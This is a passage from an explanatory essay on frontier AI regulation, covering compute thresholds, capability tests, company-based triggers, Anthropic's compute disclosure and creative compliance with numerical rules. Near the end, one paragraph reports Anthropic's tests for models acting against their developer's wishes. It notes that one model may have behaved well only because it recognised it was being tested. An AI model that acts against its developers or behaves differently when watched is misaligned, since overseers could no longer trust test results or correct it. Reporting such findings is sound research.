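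| Unknown flaws, ordinary safeguards | 50 | 10% | 1% | 5 points |
| Unknown flaws, strong safeguards | 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.05 points |
| As above, but attackers are five times as successful | 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.25 points |

The risk passes the limit somewhere between routine hacking and exploiting unknown flaws, so the company sets its capability threshold at the latter. Tests then show that Heron can exploit unknown flaws, so the company must add safeguards before release. It decides to sell Heron only to vetted customers and to monitor how they use it. If the tests had shown that Heron could do only routine hacking, the company could have released it with ordinary safeguards.

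Finally, the company checks the risk threshold directly. With the strong safeguards, it estimates the risk at half the limit. But if attackers are five times as successful as it assumed, the true risk is two and a half times the limit, and nobody has good data on how successful they would be. This is why Koessler and colleagues don't want a risk estimate to settle the matter alone. They suggest that a result above the limit could oblige the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests with outside experts.

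### From principles to rules

The filter establishes that Heron's developer has duties but gives little guidance on how detailed they should be. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with open-ended duties, or high-level principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely supervise how companies meet these duties and write more specific rules as good practice develops.

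The supervision would be demanding. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would also have to hire people who could tell a good safety case from a bad one.

Schuett and colleagues give four questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be:

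- How well do people understand the risks?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce them?
- How important is legal certainty?
- Do the companies' own incentives fit the purpose of the law?

A second set of questions helps decide whether a legislature, a regulator or a technical standards body should fill in the detail: who has the expertise, how often the requirement will need to change, whose incentives fit the purpose, and whether the delegating body can oversee the one doing the work.

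The answers are quite different for two of the requirements they consider.

| | Securing model weights | Testing for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding of the problem** | Theft is familiar, but attacks specific to AI are less certain | Poor, and the risks change quickly |
| **Known good practice** | Some, from ordinary cybersecurity | No agreed practice in 2024 |
| **Who has the expertise** | National security agencies as well as companies | Mostly the developers |
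| **Recommended form** | Moderately specific, with detail from regulators and technical standards bodies | Abstract, even in technical standards |

A regulator could reasonably require, for instance, that no single employee can copy a model's weights. Prescribing a test for dangerous capabilities would be harder, because testers have to draw out abilities that a model doesn't show at first. The best method for doing this varies between models, so if a rule required one method, a dangerous model could look safe.

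The recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction. Regulators began with detailed rules, but the industry found them burdensome and they did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Regulators moved towards principles from the 1990s. However, the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the American military had developed the technology first. AI regulators know less than AI companies, so the nuclear precedent is a weak guide to whether rules or principles should come first.

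California's SB 53 follows part of this plan by letting developers write their own safety frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (2026) says the law also gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, but that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Without that ability, the state would start with open-ended requirements, as Schuett and colleagues want, but have too little of the supervision they also call for.

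ARI, an American advocacy group that wants enforceable federal rules, argues against waiting. It says all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. This is a strong objection to letting companies supervise themselves, but it is weaker against Schuett and colleagues, because they also assume that companies' incentives differ from the public interest and would let regulators correct bad practice from the start.

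Companies could help write the later rules without having the final say. Lawfare describes a proposed self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A developer could appeal to a supervising government agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, but supporters reply that carefully designed governance and supervision can reduce this risk.

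### Devices that soften a number

A legislature can also make the filter less rigid, as the EU AI Act does. A *rebuttable presumption* treats one fact as proof of another until someone shows otherwise. This reduces over-inclusion because the developer of a large model can argue that the model is harmless. *Designation* reduces under-inclusion by letting an official add a model that falls below the threshold.

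Adding a second test to a compute threshold can make a law narrower or wider. The American state laws apply their main duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A law that covered developers above either threshold would also reach high-revenue companies that train efficient models below the compute threshold.

Even with these devices, the compute threshold largely determines which models are covered, because tests of AI models often give unclear results. When the evidence is unclear, a model above the threshold stays covered if its developer has to prove it safe, and a model below the threshold stays exempt if a regulator has to prove it dangerous.

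Developers do lose some certainty. Without designation, a company with a model at a tenth of the threshold would know that the law doesn't apply to it, but designation means the law could apply later.

In the United States, courts could also overturn an agency's decision to designate a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two relevant changes in American law. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, as they did under *Chevron* deference. Under the newer major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress could reduce the risk by stating plainly which models an agency may designate and why.

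### Regulating the company

Compute and capability thresholds both select models for regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes selecting mainly companies instead. Its sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The paper presents the figure as an illustration.

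They argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a secret algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, as when one is a skilled autonomous agent and a much weaker one can explain how to make a biological weapon. A law about the company's activities as a whole can cover all of these dangers.

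A company-based trigger also avoids the question of when a change to a model creates a new one. A law about models has to answer that question because developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a covered company report major new capabilities at regular intervals, and any major decisions it makes between reports, whatever it calls its models.

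They also give the example of a developer that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a second model with that design and stays below the compute threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the second model should also be covered because a covered model helped create it, a question they can skip under a spending trigger.

The spending trigger has its own unclear terms, though. In the sample law, research counts if it aims at models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition" and meets other conditions, so somebody has to judge whether a project qualifies. How much a company spent can also be unclear. If it buys $3 billion of chips, expects them to last five years and uses 40% of their capacity for research, it might report $1.2 billion of research spending at once or $240 million a year. Only the first figure exceeds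 the threshold. The largest developers would probably exceed it under any accounting method, so the choice of method would mainly matter for smaller ones.

A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit that they don't have a very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models from small developers, but maintain that the largest developers would still need special rules.

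They also consider hybrids, in which one large model brings the whole company under the law. California's proposed SB 27 would combine a similar spending test with a compute threshold, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27*.

### Blind spots, weak tests and discretion

Combining thresholds with duties does not remove the faults of either. Suppose a second developer trains a model called Wren with 8 × 10^25 operations, and it finds unknown flaws as well as Heron does. Under a plain threshold of 10^26, Wren would never reach the testing stage.

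Transformer replies that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It adds that a law could count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or could cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It calls this last option "a bit of a fudge". The option also partly defeats the threshold's purpose of sparing smaller models from testing, because someone has to test Wren to find out that it is similar to Heron.

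Ordinary benchmarks might be cheap enough to use as a first filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. That definition could well include Wren, but its developer could find out only after training. Even a model that a first filter catches may change later, such as when its developer gives it new tools. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore accepts compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen, but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

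Capability tests may be too unreliable for the legal role they would have. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that tests for dangerous capabilities can't address unknown ways a system could fail. It proposes keeping compute as the main trigger and using broad capability tests to adjust the threshold.

The wording of a threshold can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that defines its "high" threshold as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". The company's own advisory group approved the analysis behind it. A court would have to decide what "significantly" means, much as it would have to decide what "reasonable" means under a duty of reasonable care. Heron's threshold is more precise because it names a task that a tester can set, but it covers only that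 task.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that developers will avoid looking for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings them under the law. The three-stage system partly addresses this problem because compute triggers the duty to test. A developer above the threshold can't avoid the law by refusing to look, but it could still run weak tests.

Koessler and colleagues recognise a similar problem with risk estimates and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Schuett and colleagues also want independent parties to test models. Neither group claims the tests are precise. Koessler and colleagues argue only that capability tests are significantly less uncertain than risk estimates, and so are the better basis for decisions for now.

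Each way of softening a threshold also gives officials back some of the discretion that a fixed number removes. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". A developer then can't tell what it would have to change to get approval, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat its competitors the same way.

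Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators will need much discretion, because they think premature rules would often fail to make models safe. A compute filter at least confines that discretion to a few large companies, and a legislature can require officials to publish criteria, give reasons and allow appeals. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal body define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks. Officials would then make the main judgement once for all companies, before any dispute over a particular model, though they would still have to choose the tests.

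## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

A compute threshold is useful as a first filter only if most dangerous models are above it. It is a classifier, a test that sorts cases into two groups, and it can err by missing a dangerous model or by flagging one that isn't dangerous. In the invented example of 1,000 models, 20 were above the threshold, including four of the five dangerous ones. The threshold therefore missed one dangerous model and flagged 16 that weren't dangerous.

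Nobody can calculate these figures for a real threshold, because there is no agreed list of dangerous models. Researchers usually study capability instead, since a model normally has to be good at something before it can do great harm with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some specialised systems might be dangerous in one area despite scoring badly on general benchmarks.

For some kinds of harm, compute may not separate dangerous models from the rest. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for several harmful campaigns using small models with the compute needed for ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and detecting spam. It concludes that limiting access to compute enough to block the attacks would significantly disrupt business and academic work. A legal threshold set that low would have the same problem. The case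 for compute thresholds therefore rests on dangers that require a highly capable general-purpose model.

### When more compute meant a better model

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Among models trained with the same recipe, capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. With b for capability and C for compute, the relationship is:

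b = k × ln(C) + constant

The estimate of k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10) ≈ 0.39 units of capability, whatever the starting point.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise reports that more compute lets developers train larger models on more data, which improves results across many tasks. According to Epoch AI, when the EU was drafting its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it consistently produced stronger models. Legislators therefore had good evidence for choosing a compute threshold at that time.

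However, the straight line holds for models with the same recipe. A regulator has to compare models from different companies and years, whose recipes can differ greatly.

### A worked projection

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that they added about 0.297 units of capability a year with compute held constant. Dividing by k converts this into an equivalent saving in compute:

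e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year. This figure is very uncertain, with estimates across three families of models ranging from 1 (no saving) to 50. A separate calculation for frontier models gave a central figure of 9 and a range of 3 to 40. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate that efficiency doubled every eight months, or improved 2.83 times a year.

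Suppose a dangerous ability, such as Heron's skill at finding unknown software flaws, first appears in models trained with 10^26 operations, and a legislature sets its threshold there. If the compute needed to produce that ability falls by a factor of g each year, it will be 10^26 ÷ g^t operations after t years.

| Yearly factor (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall tenfold |
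|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 9 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 13 months |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could reproduce the ability after three years with less than half a percent of the original compute. At Clark's 2024 prices, the training run would cost about half a million dollars instead of $104 million. The American threshold of 10^26 is already a little over three years old, counting from the revoked executive order.

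The later columns may exaggerate the fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs. Compute budgets were meanwhile growing about fourfold a year, so some of what looks like steady progress in methods may come from using those methods at a larger scale. A developer with little compute would then get less than the full sixfold saving each year. The evidence is partly extrapolated from experiments, but it is a good reason to distrust the smallest numbers in the table.

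The projection also assumes that danger depends on a fixed level of ability. That seems right for instructions for making a pathogen, which don't become safer when more people have them. But a tool for finding software flaws may become less dangerous once defenders have used similar tools to fix their systems. If danger depends on being ahead of everyone else, a fixed threshold misses fewer dangerous models than the table suggests, but it also catches more and more models that are no longer dangerous.

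### Epoch AI's three issues

If better pre-training were the only change, legislators could lower the compute threshold from time to time. Epoch AI concedes this but raises three issues that a lower threshold probably wouldn't solve.

First, some kinds of training add much more capability per operation than others. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of OpenAI's o1 that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and spent longer on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, though it is guessing that o1-high was built on GPT-4o.

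Under the straight-line relationship above, 10% more compute should add only 0.168 × ln(1.1) ≈ 0.016 units of capability. Better methods add that much in about three weeks. Two very different models would therefore have almost the same compute total under a law that adds pre-training and reasoning compute together.

DeepSeek, a company with limited access to chips, provides a similar case. Its R1-Zero model scored 10% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. Pre-training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and according to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much. The total was roughly 4 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold.

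Among OpenAI's models, pre-training loss, the measure that scaling laws predict from compute, has also been a poor guide to capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. A fuller set of figures appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published.

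| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 scored higher. The public estimates that CSIS used put GPT-4.5 above 10^26 operations, but not o1 or o3. If those estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the two models that were more capable.

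Reasoning training may not stay this productive as companies use more compute for it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that xAI used about 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 after pre-training, reportedly about as much as for pre-training. Performance did not seem to improve much, perhaps because reinforcement learning is very inefficient at that scale. Ord calls this evidence inconclusive. If later cases confirm it, some models will be less capable than their training compute suggests, and the threshold will give more false alarms.

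Epoch AI's second issue is that the usual total leaves out some of the ways developers use compute. One is distillation, in which they train a model on a larger model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Companies now distil many of their cheaper models, including the small and medium versions of Meta's Llama 4. A regulator who sees only the final training run would think such a model much less capable than it is.

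Synthetic data and reward models can have the same effect. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, although Epoch AI considers phi-4 an extreme case. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

A legislature can count some of this compute toward the total, as the European Commission does with compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data. But researchers don't understand well how much each use of compute contributes to capability, or how the uses interact, so even a more complete total could be a bad guide to what the model can do.

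Third, a finished model's abilities depend on what people connect it to. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files and programming tools, which makes it a far better programmer. OpenAI's o3 also performs significantly better with tools than without. Training compute stays the same in both cases.

Capability has grown faster since these methods spread. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capability index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Pre-training compute had been growing about fivefold a year until then, and Ord thinks its growth has since slowed. Larger pre-training runs don't easily explain the acceleration, though the timing doesn't prove that reasoning training caused it.

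### Letting a model think for longer

Developers and users can also improve a model's answers by using more *inference compute*, the computation the model does each time it works on a task. For example, a model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer.

Ord gives an example from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero chose its moves by searching through possible continuations and reached a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. Without the search, the same trained model was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

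For language models, Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. In one of Ord's examples, a model trained with 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds, performs like a model trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference compute.

Only the upper half of the estimate supports this example. An increase of 10,000 times is four tenfold steps. If each step is worth a threefold increase in pre-training, the total gain is 3^4 = 81, and the model performs as if its developer had used about 8 × 10^25 operations. If each step is worth a tenfold increase, the equivalent is 10^28 operations. Reaching Ord's figure requires a gain of about 5.6 times per step. Gains also often level off after a few tenfold steps, and getting past these plateaus takes a lot of research. But companies have been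 making progress on this, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Using a lot of inference compute is expensive, so it increases some dangers more than others. If a model needs 100 times more computation per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, which makes it harder to run a huge number of copies at once. This matters much less to a criminal who needs good answers to a few questions about making a biological weapon. Ord notes that inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for this kind of misuse.

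According to *Beyond Training*, no existing law with a compute threshold uses inference compute as a trigger. Europe's Code of Practice does require developers of covered models to consider inference compute in their risk assessments. That requirement doesn't apply to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission designates it.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took much less.

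According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, McCandlish said that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expect, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. As AI takes over more algorithm research, progress could speed up even if training runs don't get much larger. McCandlish argued that laws should therefore also consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, and added that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation.

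The disclosure matters because *The Closing Window* (2026) says that training thresholds work only if models below them are not dangerous. If some of the most capable models of 2026 were below 10^26, falling below the American threshold no longer guarantees that a model is not dangerous.

But the post gives no total for any model and doesn't identify the models below the line. The figures include reinforcement learning, but may or may not include synthetic data, teacher models and abandoned runs, which can nearly double a total. The method of counting could decide whether California's law treats a model at 9 × 10^25 as a frontier model, but it probably wouldn't change the result for one that took "considerably less".

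"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post by backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models took more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, while Opus versions 4.5 to 4.8 took less. If that is right, the threshold would still cover the company's strongest models but miss the next tier. Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, so the disclosure suggests that even a careful outsider's estimate was at least three times too high.

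Nesov also estimates that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that better methods have since made training about three times more efficient. If both figures are right, Fable 5 was clearly above the American threshold when Anthropic trained it, but a developer using the newer methods could now build an equally good model with about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold.

Other companies appear to have used more compute for some of their models. Public estimates put Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10^26, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably passed that level. These are mostly outsiders' estimates, so they could be as far off as Nesov's was. McCandlish doesn't know competitors' figures either, but believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than they do.

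A threshold of 10^26 would have separated two earlier models of about equal capability, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. Anthropic told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It scored 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month and which public estimates put above 10^26, scored 137. The small difference may mean little, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

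Anthropic has a commercial reason to say that it trains models efficiently. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a lower threshold, which the company expects to affect it more than most developers. Publishing the information also gave up some competitive advantage. The disclosure is therefore fairly strong evidence that a 10^26 threshold misses some very capable models, but weak evidence about how many it misses or whether they include the strongest.

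Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further on the same day, 机器之心 reports. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even without limiting the speed of its research. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning would require so much of it. A company's total compute or research spending might then still identify the leading developers when the size of individual training runs no longer did. This would strengthen the case for regulating companies instead of models.

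A single model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to bring Anthropic under the American state laws. However, California's law requires a published report only for new models above that threshold, so Anthropic could release a smaller model without one.

Kaplan's article also suggests that size may be a poor guide to the danger of a model acting against its developer's wishes. Anthropic ran automated tests for such behaviour on four models, with lower scores meaning less of it. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with larger and stronger pre-trained bases behaved better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved well because of it. A better-behaved model can also do more damage if someone steals or misuses it, so the result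 doesn't mean that large models are safer overall.

### The critics of 2024

Some critics expected these problems. In July 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She also warned that inference compute could change a model's risk without any more training.

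The first claim has held up well. Two months later, OpenAI announced o1 and published a chart showing that performance improved with both reinforcement learning and inference compute. The prediction that thresholds would fail to reduce risk is harder to judge, because Californian developers have had duties under a compute threshold only since January 2026, and nobody knows what they would have done without the law. McCandlish's example of the Hugging Face incident supports Hooker, but it is a single case from a company that was arguing for a different threshold.

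Governor Newsom was partly right when he warned in September 2024 that smaller and specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. Smaller general-purpose models have matched or beaten some larger ones, as o3 did with GPT-4.5 if the public estimates are correct. There is less evidence about specialised models. The worry about them is plausible, but general capability scores can't show whether it is correct.

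### Compared with what?

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this evidence. A first filter has to find models worth examining, and do so better than the other available methods, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what a model can do. Epoch AI still thinks compute could serve as this first filter, and expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute.

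Ord gives a further reason to keep thresholds. Models that took a lot of compute to train can also use more inference compute, so a large model will often stay ahead of a small one given the same extra thinking time. Reasoning training and better tools help large models too. These methods weaken the connection between training compute and capability but don't reverse it.

A filter can get much worse and still be useful. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 models, the threshold still selects 20 but now catches only two of the five dangerous ones. Picking 20 models at random would catch 0.1 on average, so the threshold does 20 times better than chance. At $500,000 per model, testing the selected models would cost $5 million for each dangerous one found, compared with $100 million for testing every model.

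The threshold still misses the other three models. If each could cause a catastrophe, saving $490 million on tests would be a poor reason to leave them unexamined. The defenders' reply is therefore much stronger when a law has another way to find the models its threshold misses. The European Commission can designate such models, but California has no equivalent power.

Ord suggests adding a second threshold. A law could cover models pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers have trained them to use large amounts of inference compute. This would cover many reasoning models that the present American threshold does not. But officials would have to decide which kinds of later training count, and Ord accepts that this would make the threshold less clear, when compute thresholds rely on being clear.

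## Do firms meet the number and miss the purpose?

A company that knows exactly where a legal duty begins also knows how to stay just short of it. Applied to compute thresholds, this becomes an objection with four steps:

1. Duties that begin at the threshold cost developers money.
2. A developer can lower its compute total more cheaply than it can make its model less dangerous.
3. Some developers will therefore lower the total and leave the danger unchanged.
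4. The threshold will then miss dangerous models that it would have caught if nobody had tried to stay below it.

Most of the disagreement is over the second step. Heim and Koessler reject it when the training method stays the same, because a developer that cuts compute then usually gets a weaker model. Their argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because developers have since found more ways to add capability after pre-training.

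### Imperfect, outdated and gamed proxies

This objection is about how people react to a proxy. If drivers slow down for a speed camera and speed up again once they have passed it, the camera's readings no longer show how fast people drive. Two other complaints about proxies are easily confused with this one, but they don't depend on how people react. A speed limit that allows fast driving in fog is flawed from the day it comes into force, and a limit goes out of date if cars later get much better brakes.

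| Fault in the proxy | Would it exist if no law used the number? | How it shows in the data | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect | Yes | Present from the first day | A small biology model that is dangerous |
| Outdated | Yes | Grows as technology changes, even where no law applies | Better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs |
| Gamed | No | Appears near the threshold, or after the law starts | A developer plans a training run around the threshold |

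Only the last row supports the objection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently matched GPT-4.5 with less compute, but that alone isn't evidence of gaming the threshold. Efficient training saves money even where no law sets a compute threshold.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. For example, a measure of the money supply could track spending quite well until a central bank tried to use it to steer the economy.

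In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim, known as *Campbell's law*, that heavy reliance on a numerical indicator corrupts the indicator and distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. If a school's funding depends on test scores, teachers may drill pupils for the test, and the pupils may learn less. A compute threshold could have a similar effect if a developer skipped safety training to keep a model's total compute just under it. The model would then be more dangerous than if the threshold did not exist.

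### Creative compliance

McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes *creative compliance* as meeting the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it. The paper draws on McBarnet's interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and on research with Christopher Whelan into British company accounts. It distinguishes creative compliance from breaking the law. A tax evader might carry undeclared cash abroad in a suitcase, while a creative complier has a legal opinion that the arrangement is lawful. Even if a court later disagrees, the complier can usually avoid the penalties and stigma of fraud.

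McBarnet's main example is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts. Company B counted as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on its board. So A would take half the shares and A's bank the other half, and each would appoint half the directors. But A's directors had two votes each, so A controlled every decision B made. B was still not legally A's subsidiary, and its debts stayed out of A's accounts.

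Precise definitions help people who want to practise creative compliance, because they show exactly what an arrangement has to avoid. But McBarnet doesn't think precision is enough to cause it. A company must also regard the law as material to work on and have the money to pay for that work. Frontier AI companies certainly have the money, but it is much harder to know whether they see the law that way.

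### French companies with 49 employees

A French company takes on several duties when it reaches 50 employees. For example, it must set up a works council to represent its staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, and introduce a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the effect of this threshold in tax records from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers.

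The number of companies normally falls smoothly as company size increases. In France, unusually many companies had just under 50 employees, and the number dropped sharply at 50. About 12% of companies stayed at exactly 49 employees for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Garicano and colleagues used this pattern to estimate that the duties that begin at 50 employees cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

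These figures come from companies' own tax declarations. Garicano and colleagues doubted that false declarations explained much, because employers risked fines and prison and the state had 2,190 inspectors. They also found that investment per worker rose near the threshold, as it would if companies were buying machines instead of hiring.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, challenged this conclusion using payroll records, which are harder to falsify. When they used these records to calculate the headcount the tax form asks for, the spike at 49 disappeared. At 50 employees, the share of companies declaring fewer people than they employed jumped from about 50% to about 70%. Under-declaring by one became more common at 50 employees, by two at 51 and by three at 52, which made the declared figure 49 each time.

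The share of companies with a works council also followed the declared number, rising from around 25% to 60% as that number passed 49. Askenazy and colleagues suggest this is because unions and employees could look up the declared figure but not easily work out the legal one. Companies faced no tax penalty for putting a wrong figure on the tax form.

The payroll evidence casts serious doubt on the idea that thousands of companies refused to hire a fiftieth worker. Under-declaring staff would also raise measured investment per worker, because the investment would be divided among too few people. However, Garicano and colleagues reported similar cost estimates from payroll data. Those estimates depend mainly on the lower number of companies at every size above the threshold, and much less on the spike just below it.

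On either account, companies responded to the number, but neither response is quite creative compliance. Actually staying at 49 employees uses an exemption the legislature granted, and declaring 49 while employing 55 is a false declaration. Splitting a company in two to stay below 50 would be closer to McBarnet's definition. But Garicano and colleagues found the same break at 50 among companies that did not belong to a group, so splitting can't be the whole explanation.

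### Leases and balance sheets

Lease accounting provides clearer examples of creative compliance. *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (Lim and Cheng, 2016) summarises the old American rules, which required a company to put new leased equipment on its balance sheet if the lease covered at least 75% of the equipment's useful life or the payments were worth at least 90% of the equipment's value. A seven-year lease on a machine that would last ten years could therefore stay off the balance sheet, which made the company look less indebted.

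Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, tested whether a less precise norm would change such decisions. In two experiments, chief financial officers applied either a more precise or a less precise norm to decide how to report a hypothetical lease. Those with the less precise norm were less likely to report aggressively by keeping the lease off the balance sheet. They also agreed with one another more, which is surprising if precise norms are supposed to produce consistency.

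The experiments also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees its accounts. A strong committee reduced aggressive reporting under the precise norm but made no difference under the imprecise one. According to Lim and Cheng, the nearly 100 executives in the study worried that regulators and courts might second-guess their decisions. Staying below 75% is easier to defend than calling a seven-year lease "insignificant".

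Later work suggests that the result depends on how the people preparing the accounts are paid. Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, gave a lease case to 135 preparers, over half of them chief financial officers. When their pay rewarded short-term results, the less precise norm again led to more cautious reporting, but when it rewarded long-term results, the more precise norm did.

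Evidence from real companies is mixed. *The standard-setters' toolkit*, a four-country study of retail and transport companies, found that removing numerical tests did not materially increase the number of leases on balance sheets. Lim and Cheng cite a study of Fortune Global 500 companies that found more aggressive lease reporting under the American rules than under the less precise international ones.

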